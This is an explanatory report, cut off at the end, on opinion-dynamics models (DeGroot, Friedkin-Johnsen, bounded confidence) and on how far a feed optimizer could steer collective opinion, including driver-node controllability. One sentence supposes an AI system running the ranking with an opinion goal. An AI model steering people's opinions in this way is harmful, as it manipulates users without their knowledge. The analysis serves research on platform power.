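# How much control a feed-ranking system could gain over collective opinion in social networks

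## Opinions, networks and feeds: the basic models

A social media feed is the stream of posts that a platform shows to one user, and a feed-ranking system is the software that selects and orders those posts. Large platforms rank posts separately for each user, so one system shapes what millions of people read. People's opinions depend partly on what they read and partly on what the people around them think, so a change in one person's feed can also affect the opinions of people whose own feeds stayed the same. Researchers in opinion dynamics, a field shared by sociologists, mathematicians, physicists and engineers, describe this process with simple equations. They can use these models to calculate how far a ranking system could move the opinion of a whole population, though the result depends heavily on the model.

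### People as nodes, opinions as numbers

The models treat a social network as a directed graph, in which each person is a node and an arrow (edge) runs from person j to person i when i sees j's opinions. The edges need a direction because people often don't see the opinions of those who see theirs. For example, a newsreader with a million followers reading her posts sees almost none of theirs.

Here, an opinion is a number from 0 to 1. For a proposed law, 0 might mean complete opposition and 1 complete support. For a factual claim, the number can be the probability a person assigns to its being true. Some models instead allow only a few fixed positions. In the voter model, each person copies the position of a randomly chosen contact. *Opinion Dynamics* (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025) surveys this model and a dozen others. A continuous scale is better for studying feeds because a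 feed may shift many people's opinions slightly without moving anyone from no to yes.

Edges record who sees whom, and the influence matrix, W, records how much each opinion counts. W has one row and one column for each person. The entry w_ij is the weight that person i gives to person j's opinion, and w_ii is the weight that i gives to their own. Each row sums to one, so giving more weight to one opinion means giving less to others. Ravazzi, Dabbene and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* that a zero can mean either that person i never sees j's opinion or that i sees it and disregards it. A feed can directly affect only whether i sees it.

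### Repeated averaging: the DeGroot model

In the DeGroot model, each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they see:

x_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(t)

Here x_i(t) is person i's opinion after round t, and Σ_j means "add up over every person j". Everybody updates at the same moment.

Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, use a network of three people that is small enough to work by hand. Person 2 sees everybody. Persons 1 and 3 see person 2 and themselves, but not each other. Each person splits their weight equally among the opinions they see, so the rows of W are (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (0, 1/2, 1/2). Suppose that the three start at 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0. In the first round:

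- person 1 moves to (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15
- person 2 moves to (0.1 + 0.2 + 1.0)/3 ≈ 0.433
- person 3 moves to (0.2 + 1.0)/2 = 0.6

Applying the same weights again gives opinions of 0.292, 0.394 and 0.517 in the second round and 0.343, 0.401 and 0.456 in the third. The gap between the opinions of persons 1 and 3 halves every round, from 0.9 to 0.45 to 0.225 to 0.1125, and all three opinions approach 0.4.

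That end point is lower than the plain average of the starting opinions, 0.433, because the three opinions are not weighted equally. Proskurnikov and Tempo calculate their weights in the final consensus as 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. Person 2's opinion has the most weight because the other two people both listen to person 2. French, who devised the first version of the model, called this weight a person's social power. It gives a first idea of whose feed would be worth changing.

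People in the model normally end up agreeing. If everyone gives some weight to their own opinion, the group reaches consensus from any set of starting opinions if and only if at least one person can influence all the others, directly or through a chain of contacts. The sizes of the weights affect which opinion the group settles on and how quickly, but not whether it reaches consensus.

The social psychologist John French published his version in 1956, with equal weights for all the opinions a person sees. Three years later the graph theorist Frank Harary corrected French's conditions for consensus and proved them. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot studied how a panel of experts could merge their probability estimates without anyone collecting them all. He allowed any weights that sum to one, and the general version is now usually called the DeGroot model.

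### Holding on to a starting opinion: the Friedkin-Johnsen model

Real groups often go on disagreeing. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson observed that a very broad class of models led to universal agreement, and asked "what on earth one must assume" to get a lasting split instead. One answer is that people never quite let go of where they began. The Friedkin-Johnsen model adds this to the DeGroot update:

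x_i(t+1) = θ_i s_i + (1 − θ_i) Σ_j w_ij x_j(t)

Here s_i is person i's starting opinion, and θ_i is their stubbornness, the weight from 0 to 1 that they give s_i in every round. The remaining weight, 1 − θ_i, goes to the same weighted average as before. A person with θ_i = 0 follows the DeGroot rule, and a person with θ_i = 1 never changes their opinion.

If all three people in the example have a stubbornness of 0.2, person 1's first update becomes 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.14, and the others are calculated the same way.

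| Round | DeGroot: persons 1, 2, 3 | Friedkin-Johnsen, θ = 0.2: persons 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100, 0.200, 1.000 | 0.100, 0.200, 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.150, 0.433, 0.600 | 0.140, 0.387, 0.680 |
| 2 | 0.292, 0.394, 0.517 | 0.231, 0.362, 0.627 |
| 3 | 0.343, 0.401, 0.456 | 0.257, 0.365, 0.595 |
| Long run | 0.400, 0.400, 0.400 | 0.276, 0.365, 0.576 |

In each round, averaging shrinks the distance between persons 1 and 3 to 0.4 of its size, and the pull of their starting opinions adds back 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The two effects balance at a distance of 0.3, where opinions stop moving, so the disagreement lasts. (Setting x_i(t+1) equal to x_i(t) and solving the equations gives the long-run opinions without running the rounds.) With enough contact between people, such a group reaches full agreement only if everyone with some stubbornness agreed from the start. Hegselmann and Krause set out this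 result alongside the DeGroot case in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*.

In *Social influence and opinions* (1990), the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen based the model on the assumption that whatever first formed a person's opinion, such as their circumstances or their position in the group, keeps influencing it during the discussion. They recovered the models of French, Harary and DeGroot as limiting cases. Their 1990 version used one weight for the whole group, but researchers later tested the form above, with a separate θ for each person, on small discussion groups.

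Comparing estimates requires attention to notation. Many papers report susceptibility, λ = 1 − θ, instead of θ, and the two are easy to confuse. At one point, Proskurnikov and Tempo describe λ = 0 as the DeGroot case, although their own equation requires λ = 1. Hegselmann and Krause write g for stubbornness, but g has a different meaning below.

Stubbornness may also change as people argue. *Intransigence or compromise* (Wang, Swartling Sennhed and colleagues, 2026) models a series of Friedkin-Johnsen discussions, each ending in a vote. Anyone whose opinion is too far from the median vote refuses to change it at all in the next discussion. In the paper's five-person example, one person starts at 1 and the other four at 0. With everyone's stubbornness fixed at 0.1, the group ends at 0.2. When the lone dissenter refuses to move after losing a vote, the group ends at about 0.71. An estimate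 that holds θ constant could therefore be badly wrong if people become more stubborn when a feed pushes against them.

### Ignoring distant opinions: bounded confidence

Bounded confidence is the assumption that people ignore opinions too far from their own. In Hegselmann and Krause's version, each person in each round adopts the plain average of all the opinions within some distance ε of theirs. This can split a population. For example, with ε = 0.3, the three opinions (0.1, 0.2, 1.0) become (0.15, 0.15, 1.0) after one round and never change again.

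The size of ε decides the outcome in larger groups too. Hegselmann and Krause started 625 simulated people at random opinions and let everyone see everyone else's opinion. With ε = 0.01, 38 opinions remained. With ε = 0.15 they settled into two camps, and with ε = 0.25 they all agreed. Those were single runs, but 50 repetitions at each of 40 values of ε showed the same progression from many opinions to two camps to one. The splits start at the edges of the scale. People with extreme opinions have neighbours on one side only, so they move inward and bunch together, and the bunches then draw people out of the thinly populated stretches between them. Once a gap wider than ε opens, the two sides never rejoin.

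In a second version, people meet in random pairs and move their opinions closer together only if they already differ by less than the threshold. According to Lorenz (2007), in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, two groups presented the two versions independently in 2000: Krause and Hegselmann, and a group around Guillaume Deffuant.

For feeds, bounded confidence differs from the two earlier models mainly in how people respond to distant opinions. In the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen models, the further a post is from the reader's opinion, the more it shifts that opinion. Under bounded confidence, a post more than ε away has no effect, and only a series of posts, each within ε of the reader's current opinion, could move the reader that far.

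### What a feed changes

A platform has far more posts for each user than they will ever read. Its ranking system can add posts from accounts the user does not follow, reorder posts from accounts they do follow, and hide some of those posts. In the model, hiding j's posts from i sets w_ij to zero and redistributes that weight among the other opinions in i's row. Reordering shifts weight within the row, because people pay more attention to the top of a feed. Adding posts introduces a new source of opinion. The feed weight, g, is the share of a person's update that comes from these added posts.

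Changing one edge in the three-person network can shift the consensus considerably. Suppose that the feed hides person 3's posts from person 2, who then divides their weight equally between person 1's opinion and their own. Under the DeGroot model, persons 1 and 2 agree on 0.15 after one round, and person 3, who still sees person 2, gradually moves down to the same opinion. The consensus has fallen from 0.4 to 0.15 without anyone writing a new post. If the feed instead ranks person 3's posts lower, so that person 2 gives weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 to persons 1, 2 and 3, the consensus falls only to 0.27.

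Adding posts has a more drastic effect. If the feed shows person 1, and nobody else, a steady supply of posts at opinion 1.0, with a feed weight of 0.1, the whole group slowly converges on 1.0, because the posts are the only opinion that never changes. The remaining distance halves about every 25 rounds. Proskurnikov and Tempo show that this is a general property of the DeGroot model, in which a single unchanging source eventually brings everyone to its own opinion if its influence reaches everyone. Any feed weight above zero would therefore give the feed complete control, given enough time, but this no longer holds if the model includes even a small amount of stubbornness.

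| Change to the feed | Long-run average, DeGroot | Long-run average, Friedkin-Johnsen with θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Person 2 sees person 3's posts lower down | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Person 2 no longer sees person 3's posts | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Person 1 sees added posts at 1.0, g = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

This three-person example shows that two analysts who agree on the network and on what the feed does can still reach very different answers by using different models, and that the choice between these two models matters most for added posts. Three people are too few to estimate the size of effects on a real platform.

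Models of opinion included outside sources before social media existed. Proskurnikov and Tempo describe a model by Michael Taylor in which mass media and other "communication sources" hold fixed opinions, and each person has a separate degree of openness to each source. If every person hears some source, directly or through others, the sources alone determine where opinions settle. Unlike Taylor's sources, a feed can show each user something different and revise the selection as users react.

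A feed optimizer is a system that, for each user, scores every possible selection of posts and shows the one with the highest expected score. It usually improves its predictions of the score by recording how users respond. The score might count clicks, replies or minutes spent in the app, but the same method could also use a score that measures how close a population's average opinion comes to a chosen value.

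### Two routes to control

A feed optimizer can move collective opinion in two ways. First, the platform's owner, or an AI system that runs the ranking, might give it an opinion goal, so that it selects posts for their expected effect on what people think. Second, it might optimize for another goal, such as engagement, and shift opinion as a side effect because the posts that score well happen to lean one way.

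Both routes can change the same entry of W. An owner who wants to lower the group's opinion could hide person 3's posts from person 2, and an engagement optimizer might hide the same posts because person 2 tends to scroll past them. In either case the consensus falls to 0.15, and the posts themselves don't show why they were hidden.

The routes still call for different estimates. With an opinion goal, the estimate should be the largest shift an optimizer could produce within its limits. With an engagement goal, the direction of the shift is also unknown, and large shifts in different groups may cancel out in the average. A shift that is a side effect of ranking for engagement counts as control only if someone has chosen its direction, as when an owner notices which way opinion is drifting and keeps the engagement goal for that reason.

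## Choosing what counts as control

Even after someone chooses a direction for opinion, their estimated control over it depends on four more choices: the outcome to measure, what the feed optimizer changes, its budget and deadline, and the feed to compare it with. Changing any one of these can turn a large estimate into a small one, even though the platform and its users stay the same.

### Outcomes

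The most demanding outcome to control is every person's opinion. In *Steering opinion dynamics through control of social networks*, Nugent, Gomes and Wolfram (2024) count control as successful only if the whole population converges on one target. Most purposes need less than that. The average opinion is a natural measure when small shifts add up, as with donations to a cause. A vote depends on which side most people are on. Modellers track this with the median, the middle opinion when all are put in order. If the median is above 0.5, the midpoint of the scale, most people lean towards yes. A fourth outcome is the spread, or how far apart opinions lie.

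These outcomes can change independently. Suppose five people hold opinions of 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.70 on a proposed law, and anyone above 0.5 votes for it. The table shows what three feeds might do to these opinions, with spread measured by the standard deviation.

| Feed | Opinions afterwards | Average | Median | Votes for | Spread | Average distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
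| No change | 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.18 | 0 |
| A | 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10, 0.30, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.325, 0.375, 0.45, 0.525, 0.575 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Feed A makes two supporters more enthusiastic, which raises the average past 0.5, but the law still fails. Feed B wins over the person in the middle and alienates the firmest opponent, so the law passes with the average unchanged. Feed C halves everyone's distance from the average and changes neither the average nor the vote.

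The same conflict appears when influence passes through a network. Saha, Ke and colleagues (2022), in *Voting-based Opinion Maximization*, give an example with four users and two candidates, in which a campaigner can make one user fully committed to the first candidate. Choosing user 1 raises total support the most after one round, from 2.55 to 3.30, but still only two users prefer the candidate. Choosing user 3 raises the total to 3.15, but all four users then prefer the candidate. A feed optimizer that maximized average support would therefore choose user 1, even though choosing user 3 would win the vote.

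Some models can't be used to estimate a feed's control over the average opinion. Zhou, Garimella and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Impact of Timeline Algorithms on Opinion Dynamics Using Low-rank Updates*, study how a feed could reduce polarization and disagreement. In their version of the Friedkin-Johnsen model, influence is equally strong in both directions along every link, and everyone gives their starting opinion a weight of 1 before the weights are scaled. The influences cancel when the long-run opinions are added up, so the average equals the average starting opinion whatever the feed does. An estimate of control over the average from this model would therefore be zero purely because of its assumptions.

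Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, offer a general measure of a platform's ability to steer people:

P = the largest value, over all actions f, of (1/n) Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here n is the number of people, z(u) is person u's current behaviour or opinion, z_f(u) is what it would be if the platform took action f, dist is a chosen measure of distance, and E is the average over chance. P is the largest value over all the platform's possible actions, so an experiment on one ranking change gives only a lower bound on P, and a small effect doesn't show that the platform has little power.

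The distance in the formula does not account for direction. The last column of the table shows this distance for the five people. Feed B has the lowest value of the three feeds, although it is the only one that changes the result of the vote. Performative power usefully measures how much a platform can disturb a population, but estimating control over a vote also requires the median.

### Levers

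Models of opinion control use four main levers, and a feed holds only some of them.

| Lever | Change in the model | Does a feed hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Add outside content | A new source of opinion with feed weight g | Yes |
| Thin exposure along existing links | w_ij falls and other weights in the row rise | Yes |
| Add links | w_ij rises from zero and other weights in the row fall | Partly, because users decide whom to follow |
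| Change how open people are | θ_i rises or falls | Not directly |

Estrada, Glendinning and Nugent (2026), in *Speaking of Opinions*, compare several ways of adding a controller to the Hegselmann-Krause model of bounded confidence. The simplest adds a push, u_i, to each person's opinion:

dx_i/dt = (1/N) Σ_j φ(x_j − x_i)(x_j − x_i) + u_i

The left side is the speed at which person i's opinion changes, N is the number of people, and φ is the weight people give to an opinion at a given distance from their own. Under bounded confidence, φ is zero for distant opinions. By choosing u_i, a controller can bring everybody to any target from any starting opinions, because φ does not apply to u_i and the push works even on someone who would ignore a distant opinion. Estrada and colleagues interpret this push as advertising or misinformation, but no real post is certain to move its reader by a chosen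 amount.

Another design lets the controller change only the weights of the links between people. This is closer to what a ranking system does, but it is weaker because people who only average one another's opinions can never move outside the range of opinions the group already holds. The controller must also prevent the population from splitting into groups that ignore each other. Estrada and colleagues conclude that pushing opinions directly is more powerful but may be less realistic than altering the balance of what people see on social media.

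Even a target within the range can be unreachable. Suppose the target is 0.5, one person is at 0.49, and everyone else is at 0.7 or above. If that person listens to the others, they may pull the person past 0.5 before the controller can weaken the links. Every opinion is then above the target, and averaging cannot bring them back down to it. Nugent and colleagues prove that starting positions like this exist for every target except the two extremes, as long as link weights can change only at a limited speed. On a large platform, somebody holds almost every position, so the range rarely rules out a target. The range matters more in small or like-minded communities.

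Added posts fall between these two designs. The closest case that Estrada and colleagues describe is a liar who shows each person a different opinion. The liar's statements pass through φ, so a lie too far from the listener's opinion has no effect. In one simulation, a liar with a tenth of the influence of the rest of the population still brought everyone to the target, because the model penalized lying only lightly. A feed optimizer that picks different posts for each reader has a similar advantage if suitable posts exist. The simulated people had no stubbornness, though, so this result probably overstates what a feed could do.

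Platforms now use added content heavily. In 2025, people spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% on Instagram viewing content from friends, according to court findings reported in PPC Land's *Federal court dismisses FTC antitrust case against Meta*. Recommended short videos from strangers dominated both apps. These figures don't mean that g is 0.83 or 0.93, because people may give a friend's opinion more weight than a stranger's video, and much of the recommended content has nothing to do with the opinion in question.

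Outsiders can use some of these methods too. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension for a field trial with 9,386 users. The extension reordered, deleted and added posts on Facebook, Reddit and X.

A platform can suggest accounts, but it can't make users follow them. *Rewiring the Majority* (Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) assumes that users adopt every link the optimizer selects, so its results on moving the median describe the best case for the optimizer. In the model, people give equal weight to everyone they follow, so someone who follows four accounts and adds a fifth cuts each existing account's weight from 1/4 to 1/5.

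Of the possible means of control, changing people's stubbornness is the hardest for a feed to use. Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis (2025), in *Countering Election Sway*, study a manipulator who tries to reverse a 50.1% to 49.9% majority by changing the stubbornness of selected people. They compare these people to the stooges in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, who gave the answers that the experimenter wanted. Ranking posts is different from recruiting stooges. It might affect stubbornness indirectly, but possibly in the wrong direction, since people may become more stubborn when they feel pressure.

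### Budget and deadline

An estimate has to limit how much the optimizer may change, because in the DeGroot model even a tiny feed weight eventually gives the optimizer complete control. Ristache and colleagues limit either the number of people whose stubbornness changes or the total size of the changes. Zhou and colleagues treat the feed as extra links and suggest that these might add 10% or 50% to the total link weight, making the feed's share about 9% or 33%. They also cap how far each topic's share of each user's timeline can rise or fall, partly to keep the recommendations relevant.

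A cap on the total number of altered posts is much looser than a cap for each person. Suppose an optimizer may alter 1% of all the posts that 1,000 people see. It could alter 1% of everyone's feed, or replace the entire feeds of the ten people with the most influence. For a commercial platform, a cap for each person is more realistic, because users who see too many irrelevant posts may leave.

The deadline can matter as much as the budget. In the three-person network from the previous section, person 1 sees added posts at 1.0 with a feed weight of 0.1. The group's average then develops as follows:

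| Time | DeGroot | Friedkin-Johnsen, θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 rounds | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| After 50 rounds | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Long run | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The two models give nearly the same results for a campaign of ten rounds but completely different results for the long run. An estimate for an election should therefore use opinions on voting day, as Saha and colleagues do, rather than the values at which they would eventually settle. It should also include the length of a round, because a round in the equations could be an hour or a month.

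The objective in *Optimal control in opinion dynamics models* (Kozitsin, 2022) gives each camp of opinion a weight and adds up the weighted sizes of the camps over time, at a fixed end date, or both. Counting only the end date suits an election, while counting over time suits cases where earlier changes of mind are worth more, such as vaccination during an epidemic.

### The comparison feed

A feed's effect is the difference between people's opinions under that feed and the opinions they would have had under an alternative. In a three-person model the alternative can be no feed at all, but a real platform has to order its posts somehow. The usual choice is a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) used an experiment in which Twitter had kept nearly two million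 daily active accounts on such a feed. They measured amplification, or how much more often people saw certain posts under the personalized ranking. Amplification describes only what people see, so estimating control also requires showing how their opinions respond.

A chronological feed isn't neutral, because it depends on whom people follow, and earlier recommendations influenced those choices. Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich show this with a small simulation in *The Myth of the Algorithm* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). One hundred simulated accounts with the same distribution of interests saw ranked posts and sometimes followed the accounts that posted them. The ranking unfairly boosted a few accounts. After 50 rounds, the researchers compared how often those accounts appeared in the ranked feed and in a chronological one. They measured no amplification, however large the boost,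 because the boosted accounts had gained so many followers that the chronological feed favoured them just as much. If the earlier rounds had been fair, a large boost would have made those accounts appear roughly four times as often in the ranked feed as in the chronological one.

Chronological feeds also affect what users see. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* reports that consenting Facebook and Instagram users who were moved to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) found that news links made up 3.26% of posts in Twitter/X's chronological feed and 0.94% in its algorithmic one, and that the chronological feed's news was more extreme and closer to users' own politics. A feed optimizer could therefore seem moderating when compared with a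 chronological feed, even if it would seem polarizing when compared with another baseline.

*Modelling Opinion Dynamics in the Age of Algorithmic Personalisation* (2018) instead uses a random selection of friends' posts as its baseline. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) uses two baselines, one of which is the share of matching videos that each automated test account saw before personalization took effect. For an optimizer with an opinion goal, the best baseline is usually the platform's existing ranking, because users would otherwise have seen that ranking.

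Besides naming the baseline, an estimate of control needs to account for which posts each feed can show and when the feeds are compared. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) notes that X's two feeds differ in which posts are eligible as well as in their order, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of ranking. Northwestern University (2026) describes a study in which an engagement-based feed raised the amount of moral outrage and political content by about 37% before an election and nearly 80% after it, relative to the same chronological baseline.

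The effect of a new feed can also depend on how many people switch to it. An experiment that moves a few users to a new feed leaves the rest of the network almost as it was. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, simulated a switch to a chronological feed for all the users in their data on Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022. In the simulation, audiences became less segregated in every month. This is a change in who shares whose posts, so it doesn't contradict experiments that found no change in individual attitudes.

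### A checklist for published claims

A complete claim might read: "Under the DeGroot model, giving added posts at 1.0 a tenth of person 1's updates raises the group's average by 0.16 within ten rounds, compared with leaving the feed unchanged." For a claim that leaves something out, these questions help to find the gap:

1. Does the number describe what people saw, what they did or what they thought? If it describes opinions, is it about everyone, the average, the majority or the spread?
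2. Could a feed actually make the change in the model, or does the model push opinions directly?
3. How much of each person's feed may the optimizer alter, and can it concentrate its whole budget on a few people?
4. When does the measurement take place, and how long is one round in days?
5. Which feed is the comparison, does it draw on the same posts, and how many people switch?

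## Counting driver nodes

Some claims about control are about how many members of a network an outsider would have to steer to steer everybody, rather than how far opinion would shift. Network scientists took the method for counting these people from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with guiding machines and other systems by outside signals. The method assumes the most demanding goal, which is to bring every person to any chosen opinion. Its results depend heavily on how the model treats the weight people give to their own opinions.

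### The rank test

The theory starts from a linear system:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here x lists the opinions of all N people, and dx/dt is the speed at which those opinions change. The matrix A describes the network, and its entry a_ij is the strength with which person j's opinion affects person i's. This is like w_ij in the influence matrix, except that the rows of A need not sum to one. The outside signals, u, can vary over time, and B specifies which signal reaches which person. The system is controllable if signals can be chosen to move it from any starting opinions to any target opinions in finite time.

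In 1963 the engineer Rudolf Kalman published a test for this. It uses the matrix

C = [B, AB, A²B, …, A^(N−1)B]

and the system is controllable if and only if C has rank N, meaning that N of its columns are independent of one another. The columns of B show whom the signals move directly, those of AB whom they move through one link, those of A²B through two links, and so on.

*Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2016) applies the test to a hub with two followers, where only the hub receives a signal. The columns of C are then (b₁, 0, 0), (0, a₂₁b₁, a₃₁b₁) and (0, 0, 0). Only two are independent, so the system fails the test. Suppose that both followers start at 0.5 and that follower 2 responds to the hub twice as strongly as follower 3. Follower 2 then always moves twice as far as follower 3, in the same direction. The controller can bring them to 0.7 and 0.6 but never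 to 0.7 and 0.4. Sending a second signal to either follower removes this restriction.

The test is impractical for a large social network. It requires knowing every weight in A, and nobody knows how much each user of a platform values every other user's opinion. Finding the smallest sufficient set of people would also mean repeating the test for almost 2^N combinations.

### Unreachable people and dilations

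In 1974 the control theorist C.-T. Lin defined a system as structurally controllable if some choice of weights for its existing links makes it controllable. If one choice works, almost every other choice works too. The exceptions require an exact coincidence between weights, which a slight change to one weight would remove. An analyst can therefore judge a network's controllability from a map of its links, without knowing the weights.

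Lin proved that only two things can prevent structural controllability. One is an unreachable person, whom no signal can reach through any chain of links. The other is a dilation, a group whose members together listen to fewer sources (people or signals) than there are members. The hub's two followers form a dilation because both listen only to the hub.

Exact coincidences between weights are rare in measured data but common in opinion models, which often give everyone equal weights. Suppose that everyone sees everyone else and gives every opinion the same weight. Liu and Barabási's results for such networks show that this one needs N − 1 signals, because people who compute the same average respond to a signal in the same way. An analysis of the links alone would give a count of one.

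### Maximum matching

Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, turned Lin's conditions into a count. They used matchings. A matching is a set of links in which no two links start at the same person and no two end at the same person. A person is matched if one of these links points to them. A maximum matching contains as many links as possible, and |M*| is the number of links in it. The minimum input theorem then gives the number of driver nodes:

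N_D = max(N − |M*|, 1)

The driver nodes are the unmatched people, each of whom needs an independent signal. If everybody is matched, the network still needs one signal from outside.

A network of six people, A to F, shows how this works. B and C see A's posts, D sees the posts of C and E, and E and F see each other's. Nobody gives any weight to their own current opinion, an assumption that matters later.

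1. Only A, C, E and F have an audience. Each can start at most one matching link, so the matching has at most four links.
2. C's only link leads to D, so the matching includes C→D. E must then link to F, and F links to E.
3. A can link to either B or C.

Both choices in the last step give four links, so N_D = 6 − 4 = 2. If A links to B, the driver nodes are A and C. If A links to C, they are A and B. A needs a signal because A listens to nobody, and one of B and C also needs a signal because both listen only to A. A computer can find a maximum matching in a large network in at most about √N × L steps, where L is the number of links.

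Two signals are enough to control this network, but they must go to three people. E and F are matched to each other and see nobody else's posts, so no signal reaches them through the network, and the controller has to send one of the two signals directly to E or F as well. Liu and Barabási call everyone who receives a signal directly an actuator node, which gives this network three. The number of driver nodes is only the number of different signals, so having two of them doesn't mean that two people control the network.

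In a star, one hub has N − 1 followers who see only the hub. Every link starts at the hub, so the matching can contain only one link, and N_D = N − 1. For an account with 999 followers, the driver nodes are the account itself and 998 of the followers. The hub helps little with this kind of control because all its followers see the same posts, although it could still move their average opinion.

The same reasoning applies to any network with many silent users, meaning people whose opinions nobody sees. Each link in a matching must start from a different person, and silent users start no links, so N_D is at least the number of silent users. If 70% of a platform's users read without posting, at least 70% of its users are driver nodes.

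Driver nodes therefore tend not to be the well-connected people a campaign would normally look for. Liu and colleagues divided the members of model networks into three equal groups by their number of links and found the highest share of driver nodes in the least connected group. According to research summarized on Barabási's web page *controlling networks*, a person is less likely to be a driver node the more people they listen to, and the number of people who listen to them makes no difference. *Minimize Control Inputs for Strong Structural Controllability Using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a similar pattern under the stricter requirement that control work for all non-zero weights. In its social network of 180 people and about 1,000 links, the method mostly sent signals to people with few incoming links and avoided the hubs.

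### Random networks and real ones

Liu and colleagues also derived formulas for the share of driver nodes, n_D = N_D/N, in large artificial networks. For a random network, in which every possible link is equally likely, the share is approximately

n_D ≈ e^(−⟨k⟩/2)

and for a scale-free network it is approximately

n_D ≈ e^(−½(1 − 1/(γ−1))⟨k⟩)

In a scale-free network, most people have few links and a few hubs have very many. The exponent γ describes how quickly the number of people falls as the number of links rises, so a smaller γ means larger hubs. The mean degree, ⟨k⟩, counts both incoming and outgoing links, so with a mean degree of 10, the average person sees five others and is seen by five.

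| Network with mean degree 10 | Share of driver nodes | Driver nodes per million people |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.7% | 6,700 |
| Scale-free, γ = 3 | 8% | 82,000 |
| Scale-free, γ = 2.5 | 19% | 189,000 |

Both formulas are approximations that become more accurate as the mean degree rises. In both, more links reduce the number of driver nodes and larger hubs increase it. As γ falls to 2, hubs connect to nearly everyone, the network resembles a star, and almost every person becomes a driver node.

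Real social networks can need far more driver nodes than the random formula predicts. WikiVote, a record of votes on candidates for Wikipedia administrator, has 7,115 people and a mean degree of 29. When Liu and colleagues rewired its links at random, one driver node was enough. In the real network, two thirds of the people are driver nodes. Rewiring the links while keeping each person's number of incoming and outgoing links left this share unchanged, so the cause is how unevenly the links are distributed. Slashdot, a technology news site, is an exception. The same rewiring raised its share from 4.5% to 28%, so who links to whom also matters there.

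In the same paper, Liu and colleagues remark that a few individuals could in principle control some whole social networks. This is true of the smallest networks in their data. For example, one driver node is enough to control the network of a manufacturing company with 77 people and 2,228 links. Slashdot has a low share of driver nodes, but that share still amounts to about 3,700 people.

### The same message for everyone, or a different one for each

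These counts assume that each person has one opinion and expresses it to everybody who listens. Nepusz and Vicsek (2011), in *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks*, study the case where a person can send something different along every outgoing link. The changing quantities then belong to the links (edges) instead of the people (nodes). To control such a network, a controller must take over each person who has more outgoing than incoming links, plus one person from each separate part of the network where everybody has equal numbers of both. Hubs become valuable under this rule. For example, a star needs one driver node instead of N − 1, because the hub can tell each follower something different.

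Nepusz and Vicsek calculated the share of driver nodes under both assumptions for 38 real networks, including these four:

| Network | People | Node dynamics | Edge dynamics | Links reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slashdot (who trusts whom) | 82,168 | 0.045 | 0.323 | Yes |
| Epinions (who trusts whose product reviews) | 75,888 | 0.549 | 0.336 | Yes |
| WikiVote (who votes on whom) | 7,115 | 0.666 | 0.281 | Yes |
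| WikiTalk (who writes on whose Wikipedia talk page) | 2,394,385 | 0.968 | 0.022 | No |

The order of the networks almost reverses between node dynamics and edge dynamics. Slashdot has the smallest share of driver nodes under node dynamics and nearly the largest under edge dynamics, while WikiTalk's share falls from 97% to 2%. Nepusz and Vicsek attribute results like WikiTalk's to hierarchy. A network in which a few people at the top address many others is hard to control if those few must send everyone the same message, but easy to control if they can send different people different messages.

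The last column concerns the direction of influence. In data on trust, a link usually runs from the person who trusts to the person they trust, but influence runs the other way. Nepusz and Vicsek therefore reversed the links in the trust and voting networks. WikiTalk's links needed no reversal because they already run from the writer to the person whose page it is. Reversing every link changes the counts for edge dynamics. Under node dynamics, the number of driver nodes stays the same because a matching with all its links reversed is still a matching, but the driver nodes may be different people.

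Ordinary public posts are closer to node dynamics, while private messages are closer to edge dynamics. A ranking system blurs this distinction because it can show one follower an account's posts in favour of a law and show another follower the same account's doubts about it. For Twitter's 41.7 million accounts, Nepusz and Vicsek give only the share of driver nodes under edge dynamics, which is 40%.

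### When one signal is enough

In most of the networks that Liu and colleagues studied, nobody has a link to themselves. In the equation dx/dt = Ax + Bu, this means that a person's opinion doesn't change until another person or a signal moves it. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2012), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, object that most real systems also change without outside influence. Molecules decay, for example, and nerve cells return to rest. To represent this, the paper adds a term −p_i x_i for each node i, where p_i is the rate at which the node returns to its resting state.

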